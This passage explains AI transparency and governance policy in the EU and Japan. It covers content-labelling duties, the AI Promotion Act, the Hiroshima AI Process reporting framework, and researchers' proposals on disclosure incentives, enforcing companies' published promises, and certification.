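Under those requirements, companies that have put a new AI system on the EU market since 2 August 2026 must mark its text, images, audio and video in machine-readable form (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December. Companies that don't comply risk a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). The European Commission has published a voluntary code on how to comply, and in August Anthropic set out how it would mark text from its Claude models (Uuk, *The EU AI Act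 Newsletter #109*, 2026).

Since 2 August, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must also disclose it, and anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must do the same, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) quotes an exemption for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Knott and colleagues had objected to this exemption, arguing that nobody can tell how carefully an editor has read a large volume of AI text, and that readers should know in any case that the text is AI-generated.

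These duties fall on AI companies and on those who publish with AI, so they don't require social media companies to scan every post. Many platforms do some checking anyway. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) describes platforms that label posts automatically. Pinterest, for example, reads the information attached to an image and runs software that looks for signs of AI in the image itself. But according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), platforms reveal little about how they label content, and users can easily remove the marks that AI companies add.

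The group had placed some hope in US President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which asked officials for guidance on labelling and detection. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Should Europe build its own platforms?

In April 2025 Jitsuzumi co-wrote a more drastic proposal. The Forum on Information and Democracy's *The Forum publishes a call from academics to build European social media* (2025) names him as one of 11 authors, seven of whom had also written the detection paper. They argued that American technology companies were openly challenging European law, and that Europe should support local platforms designed to obey it from the start. Users would be able to communicate across platforms and move between them easily.

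The authors proposed government grants for new companies. They also suggested that the EU could suspend platforms that break its rules, or fine them and spend the money on local alternatives. They expected users to be willing to move to services that protect their privacy better.

Jitsuzumi's own research on Japanese ISPs gives reason to doubt this, since many customers would not switch provider without a large discount. Leaving a social network is harder still, because a user's friends may stay behind. Letting people communicate across platforms, as they can across phone companies, would help, but the large American platforms would have to take part. In Science Norway's *Should Europe build its own social media?*, a researcher named Buvarp also warns that separate platforms could deepen divisions between their users and those who stay on the old ones.

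The idea has since gained political support. In January 2026, 54 members of the European Parliament wrote a letter calling for European alternatives to the dominant platforms, and a planned rival to X, called W, was announced at Davos, according to Open Future's *What is a “European Alternative” to X?* (2026). They were responding to a scandal in which people used X's AI system, Grok, to make sexual images of other users without their consent, which is a more likely cause of the letter than an academic paper from the previous spring.

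## What rules for AI does he favour in Japan?

Jitsuzumi wants AI companies to publish how they manage risk, and he wants the Japanese government to reward those that do so honestly. He set out this position in a January 2026 policy recommendation with Fumiko Kudo of the University of Osaka and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo. They also suggest that the law require disclosure for riskier systems.

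He had earlier written an article on AI guidelines and trust for the journal *Nextcom* (2022) and a report for the Japan Institute of Law and Information Systems, "AI regulatory framework: the possibility of a Japanese model" (AI規制フレームワーク：日本型モデルの可能性, January 2025). He also took part in the discussions behind *Towards Responsible AI Deployment* (2023), in which the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives looked to investment and reputation, as well as regulation, to influence AI companies.

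### A law without penalties

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September. Most of its 28 articles concern what the government must do. Only Article 7 places duties on companies, which should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government policy. A company faces no penalty for ignoring either duty, according to *日本の AI 法制* ("Japan's AI legislation"), a newsletter from the law-firm network One Asia Lawyers Group (2026). The government must study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and follow up with guidance or advice. The network cites press reports that officials might also name the companies involved.

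The Act also requires the government to write a guideline in line with international norms. The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet, adopted a non-binding one on 19 December 2025. According to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of "Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development"*, companies should manage AI systems throughout their life, be open with the people they affect and show consideration for those whose data they use. Under the full guideline, companies should also explain, within reason, where their training data came from.

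In the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), adopted on 14 July, the cabinet promised to keep reviewing the rules, including the Act itself. It was worried about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake, and criminals could use them for cyberattacks. When the Diet was considering the Act, two of its committees had already asked the government that, if existing rules could not deal with new dangers, it consider regulation that would be stricter for greater risks.

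### Legal duties and incentives

Kudo, Jitsuzumi and Ema (2026), in *透明性を起点とした AI の適正性確保に向けた提言* (roughly, "Recommendations for ensuring the proper use of AI, starting from transparency"), compare two ways to get information out of AI companies. A government can require disclosure by law and fine companies that refuse, or it can leave disclosure voluntary and rely on customers, investors and the public to reward companies that disclose. The three researchers think the two can work together, as they do in company reporting, where the law makes a listed company publish some information, stock exchange rules require more, and the company may choose to add to that.

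They concentrate on incentives because AI services cross borders while countries' AI laws differ and are unlikely to converge soon. Foreign companies supply many of the AI systems used in Japan. If Japan could not enforce a reporting duty abroad, only Japanese companies would bear its cost, and people who used foreign systems would be no better protected.

The EU's AI Act can apply to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, and the EU can fine companies that break the rules. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to publish transparency reports, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. The responsible Japanese minister told the Diet in April 2025 that the AI Promotion Act also covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan. Unlike the EU and California laws, however, the Act sets no penalties.

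### Who needs to know what?

Kudo and colleagues distinguish between giving information to a particular group and publishing it for everyone. Suppose a company sells an AI system that ranks job applicants. It could give a regulator detailed test results and a record of serious errors, which might reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses if published. It would tell employers who buy the system what the system can and can't do, and they in turn should be able to explain a decision to a rejected applicant. The company could publish a summary of its safety measures and training data.

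Laws tend to concentrate on regulators and users. Incentives depend more on publication, because investors and campaigners can only reward or criticise what they can see. But the three researchers do not want companies to publish everything. They point out that a draft government code on generative AI and intellectual property, released in December 2025, would open the information it covers to everyone without distinguishing between levels of risk. Its drafters had cited EU law as a model, but EU law does distinguish between levels of risk and often limits who receives the information.

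Institutional investors such as pension funds play a large part in the scheme, and they can pay someone to read a technical report. Jitsuzumi's remedy for poor broadband relied instead on ordinary customers understanding published speeds, but few of them chose an ISP for its quality.

Shareholders have asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta to report on the risk that AI spreads false information, and Netflix to report on how it governs its use of AI. All these proposals failed, but Kudo and colleagues report 43% support at Netflix and 36% at Microsoft. Votes of that size can embarrass managers but don't oblige them to publish anything. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold shares with extra votes, so other investors have little chance of outvoting them. A privately owned developer has no public shareholders.

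### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The three researchers want Japan to build on the Hiroshima AI Process, which it launched in 2023 when it chaired the G7. The process produced a set of principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to report voluntarily on how they follow the code. They answer a 39-item questionnaire in seven sections, which cover subjects such as risk management, incidents and investment in safety research. The OECD publishes the answers on its website.

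Jitsuzumi and his two colleagues interviewed participants for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025). That November they published a guide for companies that want to take part, *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), which includes a worksheet to help staff collect the answers. Companies told the researchers that reporting revealed gaps between policy and practice and could help to win the trust of foreign customers. All of these companies had chosen to take part, so others might benefit less. The government was interested in the work. According to Tokyo College (2026), the Cabinet Office and MIC supported an event about the Hiroshima process on 27 November, the date on the handbook.

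In the handbook, Koichi Takagi of the telephone company KDDI explains that his team used generative AI to draft answers from public information within seconds, then checked them by hand. This can make reporting quick and save work, but a reader may learn little that KDDI hadn't already published. The main benefit of reporting is that anyone can find different companies' answers to the same questions in one place.

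The first 19 organisations published reports in April 2025. By November, 24 had done so, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, nine Japanese companies and a Korean preparatory school, but not Meta. The total was still only 25 by May 2026, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process*. Voluntary reporting has attracted several of the most important developers, but the incentives have so far been too weak to bring in many others.

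### Seven proposals

The January recommendation contains seven proposals to the Japanese government, which serve four purposes.

| Purpose | What the government should do |
|---|---|
| Make the law clearer | Explain how existing laws apply to AI and look for gaps; set fair procedures for its own inquiries |
| Reward openness | Strengthen the financial reasons to be open; collect companies' reports in a searchable database |
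| Enforce promises | Have someone check whether companies do what their reports say |
| Fit in with other countries | Use the Hiroshima questionnaire in Japan; compare it with foreign rules and seek recognition for the reports abroad |

Kudo and colleagues think that consumer, labour and privacy law already deals with many problems. They want the government to use its research powers under the AI Promotion Act to find out what these laws miss. The subjects they want studied include loss of control over large models, biased hiring decisions and chatbots that encourage self-harm. They also want limits on officials, because unpredictable demands for information could discourage companies.

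The financial rewards could include extra points for companies that are open about AI when they bid for public contracts. Investors could count this openness when they rate a company's social and environmental record. The government could also work with stock exchanges to select a group of "AI Trust" shares.

This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own handbook, in which they tell companies that the reports are not for scoring or ranking and that readers will value an honest admission that some work is unfinished. A company that could lose a contract or a place among the "AI Trust" shares has a reason to hide unfinished work.

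Their plan to use the Hiroshima questionnaire within Japan already had support from the same Diet committees, which had asked in spring 2025 for the reports to count as far as possible towards any reporting duty in Japanese law. The researchers would translate the questions and add a few local ones, such as whether a company publishes its privacy policy in Japanese. It will be harder to persuade foreign regulators to accept the reports, especially where the law demands information that the questionnaire doesn't cover.

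### Holding a company to its word

The most original proposal concerns promises that companies make in their own reports. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to schools might publish a report promising that outside testers will examine every new version before release. If an independent body later asked for the records and found that two of the last five versions had no such test, the authorities would treat the promise as deceptive and require the company to correct it. Kudo and colleagues do not say whether the company could withdraw the promise instead, or what would happen if it refused to act.

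The company would decide what to promise, and the government would only make it keep its word. The researchers argue that this protects companies' freedom to do research and business, and that finance already works in a similar way. It would also provide a means of enforcement, which Jitsuzumi had found missing from Japan's co-regulation of ISPs. But Japan might find it as hard to make a foreign developer correct a report as to make it publish one.

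A rival chatbot company could avoid the problem by promising only to "take safety seriously", which no inspector could prove false. Kudo and colleagues don't discuss this objection directly, but other parts of their recommendation suggest some answers.

Investors could press the rival to say more, if it has outside shareholders who care. Government buyers could also favour its competitor. Suppose a city scores bids for a school chatbot out of 100 and reserves five points for openness about AI. The careful company scores 82 on everything else and the vague one scores 84, so the five points let the careful company win by 87 to 84. But this only works if officials refuse the points to a vague report, which requires them to judge what a good promise contains. The proposal was supposed to leave that judgement to companies. A company that sells only to consumers would lose nothing under this scoring.

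Legal duties are a better answer, because a company can't avoid them by keeping quiet. Kudo and colleagues suggest using them for higher-risk AI, but call for more research instead of specifying them, and the AI Promotion Act contains no such duties. Until the Diet adds some, enforcement would fall mainly on companies that had voluntarily made clear promises, which could lead them to promise less in future. The common questionnaire would help a little, because readers could see which companies had avoided a question that others answered in detail.

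### Certification as an alternative

Fumio Shimpo, a professor at Keio University, would start from common standards rather than each company's voluntary promises. In *AI 規正論* (2023), he proposed technical standards that companies would in practice have to meet before selling AI, along with an AI commission and a law to support the system. He wanted Japan to go beyond voluntary rules without resorting to outright bans. The usual Japanese word for regulation, *kisei*, ends with a character that suggests restriction. Shimpo replaces that character with one that sounds the same but means "correct".

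In a sequel, *AI 規正論 2.0*, he builds on JIS Q 42001, which Japan adopted in August 2025 as its version of an international standard for managing AI. An organisation that follows it must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems and arrange for people to supervise them. A national centre approves the certification bodies that audit these organisations, and it approved the first two in January 2026.

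This kind of certificate covers an organisation's management but not the safety of its products. Shimpo therefore wants an "integrated certification" that covers both. If someone hacked a service robot and it injured a passer-by, the company could not excuse itself by saying its management had been sound and only the robot was at fault.

Certification is a better way to deal with a company that promises little, because an auditor would hold it to the same requirements as everyone else. But the company can do without a certificate unless the law or its customers require one. Audits also take time and money, and Ema and colleagues' handbook presents the lack of an audit as one of the Hiroshima framework's attractions for small firms. Standards can also take a long time to write. European standards bodies fell behind on the standards needed for the EU's AI Act, and the EU has postponed the Act's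 main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

Japan could combine the two approaches. A company could mention its certificate in its Hiroshima report, and an approved auditor could check the report's other claims. The December guideline already refers to both the Hiroshima process and the international management standard. In its July plan, the cabinet promised to do more work on the process and on international standards, and to add staff to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. But the plan's list of governance measures doesn't include a scheme for checking companies' promises or "AI Trust" shares.
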